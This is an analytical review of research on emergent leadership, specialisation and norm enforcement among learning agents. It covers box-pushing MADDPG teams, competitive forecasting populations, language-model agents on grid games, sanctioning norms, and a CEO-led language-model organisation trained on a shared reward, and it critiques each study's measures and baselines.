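In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, three agents have 50 steps to push a box past obstacles to a target, and they have no resource to compete for. Agent 1 starts directly behind the box, agent 2 to the right and agent 3 to the left. Each agent observes the others' positions and velocities, among other things. The researchers trained the team with MADDPG. During training, each agent has a second network, the critic, which evaluates the agent's actions using information from the whole team. During the task, each agent acts using only its own policy and observations.

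The team's objective is less purely joint than the paper's title suggests. The reward includes 1,000 for reaching the target, 50 times any reduction in the box's distance from it, and 50 whenever an agent pushes the box. On the first map, the box starts about 1.66 units from the target, so the distance term adds up to about 83 for the entire journey, less than the reward for two steps of pushing. Collisions and leaving the area each carry a penalty of 50. No term refers to leaders or roles, but the starting positions let agent 1 earn the pushing reward first.

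To measure dependence, the researchers use the gradient of each agent's policy. Let |∇ᵢⱼ| be the size of the gradient of agent *i*'s action with respect to agent *j*'s state. It is large if a small change in where *j* is, or how fast it moves, would greatly change what *i* does. Agent *i*'s net score adds up how much the others depend on it and subtracts how much it depends on them:

Dᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (|∇ⱼᵢ| − |∇ᵢⱼ|).

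Suppose agent 2 depends on agent 1 by 4 more than the reverse, agent 3 depends on agent 2 by 3 more than the reverse, and agent 1 depends on agent 3 by 1 more than the reverse. The scores are then

D₁ = 4 − 1 = 3
D₂ = 3 − 4 = −1
D₃ = 1 − 3 = −2.

The scores always sum to zero, because each gradient is added once and subtracted once. The researchers call the agent with the highest score the leader, which here is agent 1.

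The same example shows a weakness of the sum. The sum ranks agent 1 first and agent 3 last, even though agent 1 depends more on agent 3 than agent 3 does on agent 1. The three agents form a cycle, which a pecking order can show but a ranking by net scores cannot.

Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, use a measure that keeps this information. Trophic incoherence, from the study of food webs, assigns each agent a level and measures how far the links between listeners and speakers are from each rising exactly one level. It is 0 if every link rises exactly one level and 1 for a ring of equally weighted links in which each agent listens to the next. However, their own hierarchy is largely built into the simulation, whose rules give each agent an inherited ability score and make the ablest agent in a group the most likely to become its speaker.

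### How the lead changes hands

In the first teams that the researchers analysed, the highest score moved between agents as the task progressed.

| Map | First push | Passing the obstacles | Final push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles, target top left | Agent 1 (steps 0–11) | Agent 2 (12–37) | Agent 1 (38–49) |
| Two obstacles, target top right | Agent 1 (0–12) | Agent 3 (13–28) | Agent 1 (29–49) |
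| One obstacle, team passes on the left | Agent 1 | Agent 3 | Agent 1 |
| One obstacle, team passes on the right | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 |

The researchers explain the changes by position. Agent 1 is behind the box when the box needs to go straight, and one of the agents at the sides matters more when the box has to turn. This is plausible, but it is hard to predict which side should lead. On the first map, the agent from the right leads while the box turns left, but on the one-obstacle map, the agent from the left leads while the box passes the obstacle on the left.

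They also attribute a change of leader to "effort", by which they mean learning, and say that agent 2 rose from a subordinate role in this way. But they measured the scores after training, while the team carried out the task with fixed policies. Agent 2 has the same network at steps 11 and 12. Its score rises because the agents and the box have moved to places where the same policies respond more strongly to agent 2.

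The researchers then trained 18 teams, using six random seeds on each of the three maps. With the target at the top left, agent 1 kept the highest score throughout the task in three teams, while in the other three the highest-scoring agent changed between phases. Both patterns also appeared on the other two maps. The networks' starting weights can therefore determine whether a team has one leader or several, even when the task, reward and starting positions are identical.

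This undermines the claim that teams change leaders because the task requires it. If half the teams on a map do the task with a single leader, a change of leader can't be necessary. It might still help, and comparing the rewards and completion times of teams that change leaders with those of teams that don't would show whether it does.

In all 18 teams, the agents had unequal scores. The researchers count any inequality between two scores as a hierarchy, and since the gradients are continuous quantities, exact ties almost never happen. Three networks with random weights would therefore have a "hierarchy" before any training. The paper includes no untrained baseline, so it does not establish that pursuing the joint objective created the inequality. A better test would be whether the scores are more unequal after training than before it, or whether the same agent leads across seeds more often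 than expected by chance.

Three agents are also too few to reveal much about the shape of a hierarchy. Even a pair-by-pair comparison would have told the researchers little, because under the null model of Chase and Lindquist, three agents have a 6/8 chance of forming a linear order by coin toss. The researchers acknowledge that their team is small and that the findings may not carry over to agents with different objectives. A team of three can still show which starting position matters. For example, placing the trained agent 2 behind the box would help to separate the advantage of the position from that of the network.

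### Influence without authority

A high score shows that the other agents' policies are sensitive to one agent, but not why. In this task a collision costs 50, so an agent that wanders into its teammates' path would get a high score as they steer around it. The team's policies presumably also have large gradients with respect to the box's position, even though the box is not a leader.

A gradient can also miss influence. If a teammate's position has made an agent almost certain to move up, a slight shift in that position may change nothing, so the gradient is close to zero even though the teammate determined the move. A measure that considers larger changes would avoid this problem. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) compares the probabilities of one agent's actions given what another has just done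 with the probabilities averaged over everything the other might have done. The paper rewards agents for having such influence. Doing this in the box-pushing team would make influence part of the training objective, but the same comparison could be used there only to measure it.

Neither measure would establish authority, which requires that other agents take direction. Research on animals gives good reason to distinguish rank from authority. Zafeiris and Vicsek describe a flock of ten homing pigeons whose pecking order at food differed from their order of leadership in flight. The leader of a pair was the bird whose turns the other copied after a short delay. Wild baboons have a strict dominance hierarchy but tend to follow the majority of those that set off in some direction, whatever their rank. Rank and leadership can also overlap, and in one herd of cows, higher-ranking animals had more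 influence on where the herd moved. To apply the pigeon test to the box-pushing team, researchers would check whether the supposed leader changes direction first.

Researchers can observe authority more directly among language-model agents, because these agents can give each other instructions. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 707 runs in which agents shared a forum but had no assigned roles. In 149 of these runs, agents addressed at least eight instructions to named teammates, but one agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of the 149.

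In one of the five, a team of five searched for the source of groundwater contamination. Agent 2 wrote 31 of the 56 instructions, and according to the logs, its teammates carried them out. When it told agent 4 to hold back, agent 4's submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes, then recovered to 8.3 after the hold ended. Agent 4 had made the discovery the plan was based on, so authority did not go to the agent with the best result. The team finished fourth out of ten teams of its size, so there is no sign that having a leader helped.

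An agent's title does not establish its rank without this kind of evidence. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of AI coding teams, found that telling one agent it was the coordinator did not make it a leader in the team's pattern of communication. The same caution applies to the lead roles in trained language-model organisations and to the coordinators on the message board that OpenAI's agents used in 2026.

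### Rank from conflict and rank from a common goal

In Chicken Coop, an agent that dominates *k* of its five opponents earns (7*k* − 10)/5 per round on average, which is 5 at the top of the ranking and −2 at the bottom. Every agent would earn the most at the top, but against an opponent that will not yield, an agent loses more by fighting than by giving way.

Such rank can form even in a task not designed as a contest. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two agents to cross a grid to the opposite side, with a large penalty for colliding and a small one for every moment spent on the way. One agent learned to go straight, and the other learned to step aside or wait. Their positions were symmetric, so who yielded depended on which agent happened to find the reward for crossing first. That agent took the direct route,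 and the other adapted to it.

In the box-pushing team, a high score brings no reward of its own. Each agent's best action depends on where its teammates are, but some agents depend on their teammates more than others because they stand in different places. An agent at the side needs to know which way the agent behind the box is pushing, while the agent behind may need to know much less about the one at the side. Rank of this kind could arise among agents with identical interests. If so, it should shrink when their positions become interchangeable. In Chicken Coop, by contrast, agents form ranks even though they start out interchangeable.

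Changing the payoffs of Chicken shows how easily one could confuse a pecking order with a division of labour. If both agents receive the sum of their payoffs, each agent earns 3 when a hawk meets a dove, 0 when two doves meet and −20 when two hawks meet. One agent should still learn to fight and the other to yield, because the team does best when they differ, but neither has any reason to prefer one role to the other. The result is a division of labour, as in the two-job game. Rapport would be as high as in a pecking order, although the agent that yields no longer loses by doing so.

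## Division of labour and sanctioning among learning agents

In the two-job game, identical agents specialise because the team gets no reward when both do the same job. Most tasks give agents less incentive to specialise. One agent may be able to do everything alone, or a necessary job may bring no reward to the agent that does it. Learning agents that started alike have taken on different, lasting roles in some experiments but not in others.

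### Can competition alone create specialists?

According to a principle in ecology, two species with identical needs cannot coexist indefinitely. Yuhao Li's *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) argues that competition similarly leads learning programs to specialise in different things, even if they can't communicate and nothing rewards them for being different. In Li's algorithm, NichePopulation, eight learners make forecasts in domains such as cryptocurrency prices, weather and New York taxi traffic. Each domain switches between four or six "regimes", such as rising, falling, sideways and volatile markets.

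In every round, each learner picks one of five forecasting methods, based on its beliefs about how well they work in the current regime. The learner with the best result wins, and only the winner updates its beliefs. The algorithm also records each learner's affinity for each regime. The affinities start out equal and add up to 1. When a learner wins in regime *r*, its affinity for that regime rises,

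αᵣ ← αᵣ + 0.1 × (1 − αᵣ),

and the algorithm rescales all its affinities so that they add up to 1 again. With *R* regimes, the learner's specialisation index is

SI = 1 − H / log R, where H = −(α₁ log α₁ + … + α_R log α_R).

H is the entropy of the affinities, which is highest when they are all equal. The index is therefore 0 for a learner with equal affinities and 1 for a learner with all its affinity in one regime. The values below are for intermediate cases with four regimes, where a learner has part of its affinity in one regime and the rest spread evenly over the other three.

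| Affinity for the favourite regime | Specialisation index |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 |
| 53% | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.32 |
| 82% | 0.52 |
| 93% | 0.76 |

In the main experiments, a "niche bonus" multiplies a learner's result by 1 + λα, with λ = 0.3, when the current regime is the learner's favourite. This rewards specialisation directly, so the important test is Li's experiment with λ = 0.

| Domain | Index with bonus (λ = 0.3) | Index without bonus (λ = 0) | Random choice of methods |
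|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.826 | 0.501 | 0.132 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.786 | 0.314 | 0.132 |
| Weather | 0.758 | 0.305 | 0.132 |
| Commodities | 0.773 | 0.302 | 0.132 |
| Traffic | 0.573 | 0.294 | 0.103 |
| Solar irradiance | 0.764 | 0.256 | 0.132 |
| Average | 0.747 | 0.329 | 0.127 |

Li concludes that competition causes specialisation and the bonus only speeds it up. Without the bonus, the average index is indeed well above the random baseline, but Li's claim that it exceeds 0.30 in every domain is wrong for traffic and solar irradiance.

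### What else favours specialisation in NichePopulation

Li supports the conclusion with a proof that two learners with identical affinities cannot both be playing their best response when there are more learners than regimes. If *k* learners specialise in a regime worth V, each gets V/k on average, so a learner in a crowded regime should move to an emptier one. But the proof uses V/(k − 1) as the payoff for joining *k* other learners, when it should be V/(k + 1) because the newcomer adds a competitor. Suppose eight learners share four equally valuable regimes, two in each. Each learner earns V/2 and would earn only V/3 by moving, so pairs of identical specialists can persist.

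The learners in the algorithm can't move between regimes, because all eight compete in every round. Without the bonus, affinities only record where each learner has won and do not affect any learner's choices or results. Wins can still become concentrated, because a learner that wins in a rising market learns more about which methods work there and becomes more likely to win there again. Li describes this feedback in the paper's appendix, and it depends on a rule that only the winner learns.

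The record may also exaggerate specialisation. A worked example in the paper uses a different update from the one above, subtracting a fixed amount from the winner's other affinities before rescaling. When regimes are equally common, this update has almost no average tendency to return affinities to equality. The affinities would therefore wander away from equality, and the index would rise, even if every winner were chosen at random.

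The two baselines do not show how large this effect is. In one, learners choose methods at random, and in the other, they all use the same method. In both, every learner should be equally likely to win in any regime, so the indices should be similar, but Li reports 0.127 and 0.002. A run of the full algorithm with randomly chosen winners would be a better null model. A run in which all eight learners update their beliefs would show whether competition matters, and Li acknowledges that this kind of comparison is missing.

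The index also measures each learner separately, so eight learners that all specialised in the same regime would score 1 without dividing any labour. Li's paper reports that populations used 87% of the available methods on average and performed 26.5% better than groups in which everyone used the single best method. However, a single learner that picked the right method for each regime would also beat those groups, so the gain need not come from a division of labour. The designers defined the regimes by hand and chose methods that suit different ones.

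Standard multi-agent methods produced much less specialisation, with an average index of about 0.17 across four domains. Li attributes this to the methods' shared objectives. The comparison is hard to interpret because two of the three methods, QMIX and independent Q-learning, have identical scores in all four domains, which is unlikely for different algorithms.

### One training recipe and three games

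Agents that share an objective can still differ from one another. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026), small language models learned to play three games on a grid, and every agent received the whole team's reward. The models had failed completely when they had to choose single steps and turns, so Mao and Perrault gave them a menu of currently possible actions, such as "clean dirt at (4, 5)", and let ordinary code work out the steps.

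All the agents use the same frozen language model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights. In each round of training, the team plays a group of episodes. If an episode earns more than the group average, training makes every agent's choices in it more probable, and if it earns less, training makes them less probable. No part of the reward is based on roles.

| Game | Average team result | Behaviour after training |
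|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, 7 agents | 93 apples | Three agents ate, three cleaned and one barely moved |
| Overcooked, either cook can make soup alone | 6.8 soups | One cook did most of the work while the other mostly waited |
| Overcooked, neither cook can make soup alone | 7.6 soups | The cooks passed ingredients across a counter |
| Commons Harvest, 7 agents | 96 apples | About two agents harvested while the rest waited |

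In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is clean enough. An agent can't eat apples and clean the river at the same time, so some division of labour is useful. The agents with their own adapters split into cleaners on the river shore and eaters in the orchard. When all seven agents shared one adapter, they behaved almost identically and collected 0.1 apples per episode on average. The team had reached about 55 apples in some rounds of training but could not maintain that. As in the two-job game with identical policies, the agents needed some way to become different.

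However, separate adapters were not enough to produce lasting roles. When agents had to write out their commands instead of choosing from the menu, all seven ate apples and the main eater changed from episode to episode. That team still collected 60 apples on average, so a team can earn reward without fixed roles, though the teams that had them did better. In an earlier experiment, which Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) mention in an account of *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, agents learned to take turns cleaning a river, as human players did.

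The evidence for fixed roles in Cleanup is also fairly weak. Mao and Perrault checked which agents took which roles in only one training run. They report 57 to 60 apples for each of the three eaters, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 93 for the whole team.

### When reward hides what the team is doing

In the first Overcooked kitchen, each cook can reach everything needed for a soup. Agent 0 chose to load onions into pots about 69% of the time and did the later stages of the work too. Agent 1 chose to wait 72% of the time, and neither agent used the counter to hand anything over. Mao and Perrault conclude that the reward of 6.8 soups overstates cooperation, because the task does not require any.

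The second cook may have contributed more than this suggests. When each agent worked alone, agent 0 delivered four soups and agent 1 two, so agent 0 did not match the team's result. Both cooks can reach the same pots, so one could serve soup the other had started without either of them using the counter. Counting hand-offs would miss this cooperation, but logging which agent added each onion and which served each soup would reveal it.

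In the other kitchen, the ingredients are on one side and the pots and serving window are on the other. The trained agents delivered 7.6 soups together and none when either worked alone. This shows they had learned to depend on each other, but the designers had specified most of the division of labour, since neither agent could do the other's part.

Commons Harvest resembles the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, in which a stripped patch never grows back. Before training, models with the action menu emptied all six patches by about step 200 of 400. After training, about 2.5 patches survived to the end, because most agents waited while about two harvested. In this evaluation, the harvest rose from 77 to 98 apples. This 28% rise is a clear incentive for agents to learn to wait, although Mao and Perrault call the reward "nearly flat".

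The agents that wait in Commons Harvest behave much like the idle cook in Overcooked. Waiting conserves apples in Commons Harvest but probably wastes the cook's time in Overcooked, so whether it counts as restraint depends on the task. An agent loses nothing by waiting in either game, or by cleaning the river, because every agent receives the team's full reward.

### Jobs that nobody is paid to do

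An agent that receives only its own earnings has no such reason to clean. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues studied this problem in *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (2023). They placed 100 agents on a grid that wraps around at the edges, so that every agent has eight neighbours. In their settlement game, each agent chooses one of four roles at every step.

| Role | Own payoff | Effect on neighbours |
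|---|---|---|
| Hunter | Up to 6, if enough neighbours also hunt | Helps them hunt |
| Forager | Less than a successful hunter, but needs no partners | None |
| Cleaner | 0 | Stops waste from building up |
| Soldier | 0 | Protects them from attacks |

In the harshest settings, waste builds up until it subtracts 6 from an agent's payoff, and attacks reduce the payoff of every unprotected agent to zero. An agent that cleans instead of hunting loses at most 6 per step but can save its eight neighbours up to 48 in total, so the group needs cleaners. But each agent tracks its average payoff in each role and usually picks the role with the highest average. An agent that tries cleaning gets 0, so it learns to avoid cleaning, however much its neighbours benefit.

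Without sanctions, all the agents became foragers. None learned to hunt, because at least five neighbours would have had to try it at the same time. In a second game, agents graze a common pasture either greedily or considerately, or work for no reward to make the grass grow faster. All of them learned to graze greedily and soon destroyed the pasture.

### How sanctions pay for cleaning

Yaman and colleagues added a second stage to each step, in which neighbours transfer payoffs according to their roles. The norm is a table with a number *s* for each pair of roles, such as hunter and cleaner. If *s* is positive, an agent in the first role gives that amount to each neighbour in the second role. If *s* is negative, it takes that amount from each of them. The transfers don't change the total payoff, and no agent can give away or lose more than it has.

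A search algorithm develops the norm. It starts with random numbers, changes them slightly and lets the whole group learn its roles again from the beginning. The new norm replaces the old one if

average payoff − 0.2 × number of rules

goes up. The second term favours simple norms. In the setting with heavy waste and no attacks, one result had two rules: hunters take 1.45 from each neighbouring forager and give 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner.

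Suppose all hunters earn 6 before the transfers. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters receives 8 × 0.60 = 4.80, and a hunter next to one cleaner keeps 5.40. If that hunter became a second cleaner, it would receive only 4.20 from the seven hunters around it, so it earns more by hunting. The original cleaner could earn more for a while by going back to hunting, but waste would then build up around it and eventually reduce its payoff to zero.

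This also explains why the payment cannot be much higher. With a payment of *x*, a hunter gains by becoming the second cleaner if 7*x* > 6 − *x*, which means *x* must be above 0.75. In a preprint of the study, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) list ten simple norms for this setting. Under each norm, between 0.57 and 0.64 passes from each hunter to each neighbouring cleaner. In six of them the hunter gives it as a reward, and in the other four the cleaner takes it as a punishment, with the same effect on both payoffs.

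Soldiers need smaller payments than cleaners, ranging from 0.19 to 0.34 per hunter in the setting with constant attacks and no waste. This is probably because a soldier that tries hunting loses its payoff immediately if no other soldier is near, whereas a cleaner that tries hunting does well until the waste builds up.

Sanctions also got agents to start hunting. With no waste and no attacks, a single rule, either that foragers pay hunters or that hunters take from foragers, was enough for all the agents to learn to hunt and earn the maximum of 6. Since no foragers were left, the rule then had an effect only when an agent experimented with foraging.

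On the pasture, some agents became workers even in a setting where work had no effect on the grass. They helped by not grazing, much like the waiting agents in Commons Harvest. But with the penalty on rules, only four of 30 searches in this setting produced a norm that kept the pasture alive.

### What the search and the designers contributed

Yaman and colleagues compared groups with sanctions to three other kinds of learners. Selfish agents, which learned only from their own payoffs, did worst in both games. Agents that learned from their neighbours' average payoff, or from an equal mix of that average and their own payoff, did better. Groups with sanctions did best, coming closest to an upper bound that the researchers found by directly optimising the role at every position.

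The comparison is biased towards sanctions, because the search had already tested many norms in the same environment, each over a complete run of learning, while the other groups had no such preparation. The comparison still shows that selfish learners can sustain unpaid jobs if the right transfers are in place.

The agents do not decide whether to sanction anyone, because the table determines every transfer once they have chosen their roles. The search selects tables mainly for the group's average payoff. Yaman and colleagues point out that with compulsory sanctions, the right norm could steer learning in any direction. The designers specified that sanctions exist and that agents always carry them out. The search found the rules, and the agents' learning determined who became a cleaner and where.

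Compulsory sanctions avoid the second-order free-rider problem. If punishing somebody lowers the punisher's own reward, each agent would prefer to leave it to others, so enforcement becomes another necessary but unrewarded job. Yaman and colleagues assume that a further norm makes everyone take part, so their model does not explain how agents could learn to enforce a rule.

### A planted rule and learned enforcement

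Köster and colleagues studied enforcement that agents had to learn, using a game described in their earlier paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). Agents walk around a grid and eat berries, which come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every berry gives that agent only 1 point. An agent that has eaten many berries in the meantime has great difficulty learning which one poisoned it.

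In some runs, the designers made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that eats it becomes "marked", which means that it appears in a different colour to everyone except itself. Agents can fire a beam at one another, with these effects on their scores:

| Target | Agent that fires | Agent hit | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Hitting a marked agent removes the mark and earns a reward of 15, nearly as much as eating four berries. Hitting an unmarked agent incurs a penalty of 20, so firing indiscriminately is not worthwhile. If a share *q* of an agent's hits are on marked targets, it gains on average only when 15*q* > 20(1 − *q*), which means *q* must be above 57%. Firing also takes time that the agent could have spent eating.

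Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with an additional taboo on one harmless berry (a "silly rule"). The taboo on the poisonous berry helped because agents learn much more easily from a punishment soon after eating than from an effect 100 steps later. Adding the silly rule made agents learn to punish violations and obey the taboos faster and more reliably. Groups with both taboos did better in the middle stages of learning.

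Köster and colleagues attribute the silly rule's benefit to practice. If all 24 colours are equally common, an agent that eats at random breaks a single taboo about once every 24 berries, and one of two taboos about once every 12. Adding the silly rule therefore roughly doubles the early opportunities to learn to recognise, approach and hit a marked agent. Agents can use the same skill to enforce the rule about poison. Marking some agents at random, instead of adding a second taboo, would help test this explanation. If enforcement improved as much, practice at hitting marked agents would be enough to explain the benefit.

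The designers built the content of the norm into the environment, which determines which berries are taboo and marks any agent that eats them. They also rewarded agents for enforcing the norm, so these agents do not face the second-order free-rider problem. The agents learned how to punish and, once others punished reliably, which berries to avoid. In a group that has learned both, agents avoid a harmless berry only because others would punish them for eating it. This is a norm in the full sense, but the experiment does not show how a group would invent a pointless taboo.

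### Experts that nobody learned from

The agents in the berry game learned from what others did to them. Agents might also learn by watching others, which could create lasting ties between experts and followers. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) tested whether ordinary learners would learn this way.

Their main environment, Goal Cycle, contains three identical-looking goal tiles that agents must visit repeatedly in a hidden order. An agent gets 1 point for the first tile it reaches in an episode, 1 for each later tile in the right order, and −1.5 for each wrong one. After the first tile, two others remain, so an agent that guesses blindly expects

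½ × 1 + ½ × (−1.5) = −0.25.

Agents have an incentive to stop after one tile, although an agent that used its guess to work out the order of the tiles could collect points for the rest of the episode. The researchers put novices in the same world as trained experts. Each agent's colour changed from red to blue as it succeeded, so novices could see which agents were worth following.

None of the novices trained with ordinary PPO learned to follow the experts. In every run they stopped after the first tile, with a maximum score of 1, as did agents trained alone. Ndousse and colleagues explain why with a simpler task, in which an agent has to carry a key to a door and reach a goal behind it. Because PPO learns from reward, a novice that sees an expert open the door but earns no reward in that episode gets no useful learning signal from what it saw.

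The researchers then also trained novices to predict the next image they would see. An expert's unexpected move produces a prediction error even when the novice gets no reward, so the novice's network has to learn something about how experts behave. Most of the novices trained this way did better than the experts. They waited while an expert tried out the tiles and incurred any penalties, then followed it once the order was clear. Agents trained the same way but without experts still stopped after one tile.

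The new objective did not reward following experts, so following was a side effect of better prediction combined with the task reward. When the researchers removed the penalty for wrong tiles, agents did not learn to rely on experts, presumably because they could find the order themselves without losing much reward.

One follower that always trained with experts came to depend on them. It could solve the task alone earlier in training, but later it stopped exploring whenever no expert was present. When the researchers switched it to a mix of 75% solo episodes and 25% episodes with experts, it could still both follow experts and solve the task alone, and it did better alone than agents that had never seen an expert.

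## A language-model organisation trained on one shared reward

Mao and Perrault trained language models that picked actions from a menu, so the game fixed what their jobs could be. Agents that can write to one another can also invent jobs and appoint one another to them. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in organisations of up to nine agents, and tracked how these organisations changed over 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

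### What the designers supplied

One agent, the CEO, reads the task, plans an organisation and hires specialists. It gives each specialist a title, a written job description and a set of tools, and can fire any of them at any time. The designers set a limit of between zero and eight hires for each attempt. Agents share files, post in channels and send direct messages, and specialists can send structured reports to the CEO. Any agent can also read a teammate's trace, the full record of what that teammate has seen and written.

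All the agents run on the same weights. In the two-job game, agents with identical policies could not specialise, but these agents can because the CEO gives each specialist a different description to read.

For most tasks, training compares 16 organisations that attempt the same task. If an organisation earns a total reward of R, every token that its agents write receives the same advantage,

A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

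Suppose a group had only four organisations and their programs passed 200, 240, 260 and 300 tests. Their advantages would be about −1.4, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.4. Training would then make everything written by the organisation with 300 passes more probable, including both its decision to hire a tester and any pleasantries between specialists. Over many tasks, useful decisions should appear more often in successful organisations, but training does not estimate how much any one agent or message contributed.

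Each attempt has a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Without a limit, one agent that did all the jobs in sequence could earn as much reward as a team working in parallel. In a typical training step, 35% to 50% of attempts reached the limit.

The designers also subtracted reward for every place in the budget that the CEO left unfilled, so they largely specified the organisations' size. The penalty may have influenced roles too. A CEO with more places than building jobs has to give the other specialists something to do, and checking the builders' work is an obvious choice. Training without the penalty would show how much it mattered. The reward has no term for team leads, reviews or ways of dividing a plan.

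### What the model could already do

Before reinforcement learning, Zarov and colleagues trained the model on 38,374 examples written by another language model, GLM-5.2. They do not say whether any of these examples showed agents working in a team, so some may have included leads and reviewers.

The earliest measurements suggest that the model could already produce both practices and that reinforcement learning changed how often it used them. At the start of reinforcement learning, about 40% of attempts contained a peer review and 13% of hires had a reviewing title. Lead titles were rarer, making up about 1% of hires for the first 80 steps. Even a model given no demonstrations of teamwork has been trained on a great deal of human text about lead engineers and code review. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier training, together with the CEO role they imposed, may have shaped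 the organisations.

### Leads, reviews and plans

In 15 environments where organisations build software from scratch, lead roles rose during training from about 1% to 11% of hires, or nearly one for each full team of eight specialists. Early in training, all specialists typically reported to the CEO. Later, a typical CEO hired a lead developer to write the first version of the program and other specialists to extend it.

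Avalon's leads became central to their teams' communication, which is stronger evidence of rank than their title alone. Specialists read the lead's trace 15 times as often as another specialist's and sent the lead 3.3 times as many messages. The CEO inspected the lead's trace 25 times as often as other specialists' traces.

This is a hierarchy of dependence, as in the box-pushing team, but here it is based on who reads and messages whom. The evidence that leads had authority over their teammates is weaker. Leads made twice as many tool calls for production work as other specialists and used 6.5% of their calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. In one report from a chess-engine project, the lead listed the remaining faults and named the teammate working on each, but the report does not show who had assigned that work. Zarov and colleagues compare this arrangement to software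 engineer Fred Brooks's "surgical team", in which one person does the central work and the others support it.

The share of attempts with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%, but the average attempt also lengthened from 1.3 hours to 2.5. If reviews had occurred at a constant rate, the extra time alone would have raised the share to about 63%, so longer attempts could account for most of the rise. Measures that do not grow with length in this way are better evidence that reviewing increased. Agents wrote and read about 900 tokens of review per hour at the start and 2,900 at the end, and the share of hires with reviewing titles doubled to 26%.

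By the same calculation, however, longer attempts explain only a small part of the increase in offers of help. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, while longer attempts alone would have raised it to only about 18%.

In the software-building environments, the share of opening plans that gave each specialist a different component to build fell from 71% to 36%. The share in which one agent builds while others test and review rose from 22% to 49%. On held-out software tasks, the share of plans divided by component fell from 62% before reinforcement learning to 17% at the end.

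The shifts in roles varied by domain. The table shows changes in each role's share of hires, in percentage points.

| Domain | Training environments | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Building −25.8, verification +13.5, lead +11.5 | Building −7.7, verification +5.1, lead +4.8 |
| Science | Research −14.3 | Research −17.7, writing +9.3, verification +9.0 |
| Deep research | Research −10.9, verification +6.4 | Research −11.5, verification +7.4, writing +5.5 |
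| Business | Risk +5.8, building −4.2, execution −2.3 | Strategy and planning +7.2 |

In science, deep research and software, organisations moved agents from doing the basic work to checking it or writing it up. The results on held-out tasks make it unlikely that the model only learned the quirks of particular training tasks. In business, though, the roles that grew on held-out tasks differed from those that grew in training.

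The shift in software roles appeared in all 15 environments, but these results are not independent because one set of weights produced every organisation. A chance drift in the model's hiring habits would appear in all of them. Zarov and colleagues did one training run and do not claim that other runs would develop the same way. Several runs with different random seeds would show whether leads appear reliably.

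The agents also developed habits on the message board that were not directly rewarded. Thumbs-up reactions rose from about 0.5 to about 8 per attempt, far more than longer attempts would explain, and many simply acknowledged a post. The agents came to use other emoji for narrower purposes, such as marking finished work or raising an alarm. These uses are conventions, since other symbols could have done the same job. The agents probably settled on the thumbs-up because they had learned its meaning in earlier training, and its use may have grown because they needed to acknowledge messages.

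### Does the cost of communication explain the leads?

Zarov and colleagues suggest that organisations became hierarchical because communication uses resources. Nine agents have to maintain 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 links if they all talk to each other, but only eight if the other agents communicate only with a central one.

In the researchers' model, each link takes up a fraction *c* of the time of the agents at both ends. In a fully connected organisation of *n* agents, each agent spends this share of its time on coordination:

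u = c(n − 1).

A reporting tree has n − 1 links, each with two ends, so the average share is

u = 2c(n − 1)/n.

For nine agents, that is 8*c* in the fully connected organisation and about 1.8*c* in the tree.

Coordination also has benefits, which a fuller version of the model includes. Let *p* be the share of the work that agents can divide, *φ* the share of their time left for the task, *ρ* the share of their parallel work that is useful, and *d* any delay from coordination. The time an organisation needs, relative to a single agent, is

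τ = (1 − p) + p/(nφρ) + d.

With nine agents and illustrative values of *p* = 0.9, *c* = 0.05, *d* = 0.05 and *ρ* = 0.8, the fully connected organisation needs 36% of a single agent's time and the tree needs 29%. But if the tree's members duplicated one another's work more often, so that *ρ* was 0.6 for the tree and 0.9 for the fully connected organisation, both would need about a third. Fewer links therefore save time only if the agents can still coordinate well enough without them.

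The researchers fitted the two formulas for *u* to data from the last 50 training steps, choosing the best value of *c* for each. They counted messages, channels, hiring and the shared archive as coordination.

| Agents, including the CEO | Measured coordination time | Reporting tree | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| 9 | 29.1% | 28.7% | 38.4% |

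The tree formula fits well, with an R² of 0.88 (1 would be perfect), while the other formula fits worse than a constant. The tree formula also fits better on held-out long tasks, with an R² of 0.67. The comparison depends partly on counting the archive as coordination, which improves the fit of the tree formula and worsens the fit of the other formula.

However, the formula cannot explain why leads appeared. An organisation of nine in which every specialist reports to the CEO is already a tree with eight links, so the reduction from 36 links to 8 was available from the start of training, when leads were rare. If the CEO instead communicates only with a lead, and the lead with the other seven specialists, the organisation still has eight links and the same average cost. A lead may relieve an overloaded CEO, but the model doesn't limit how much one agent can handle.

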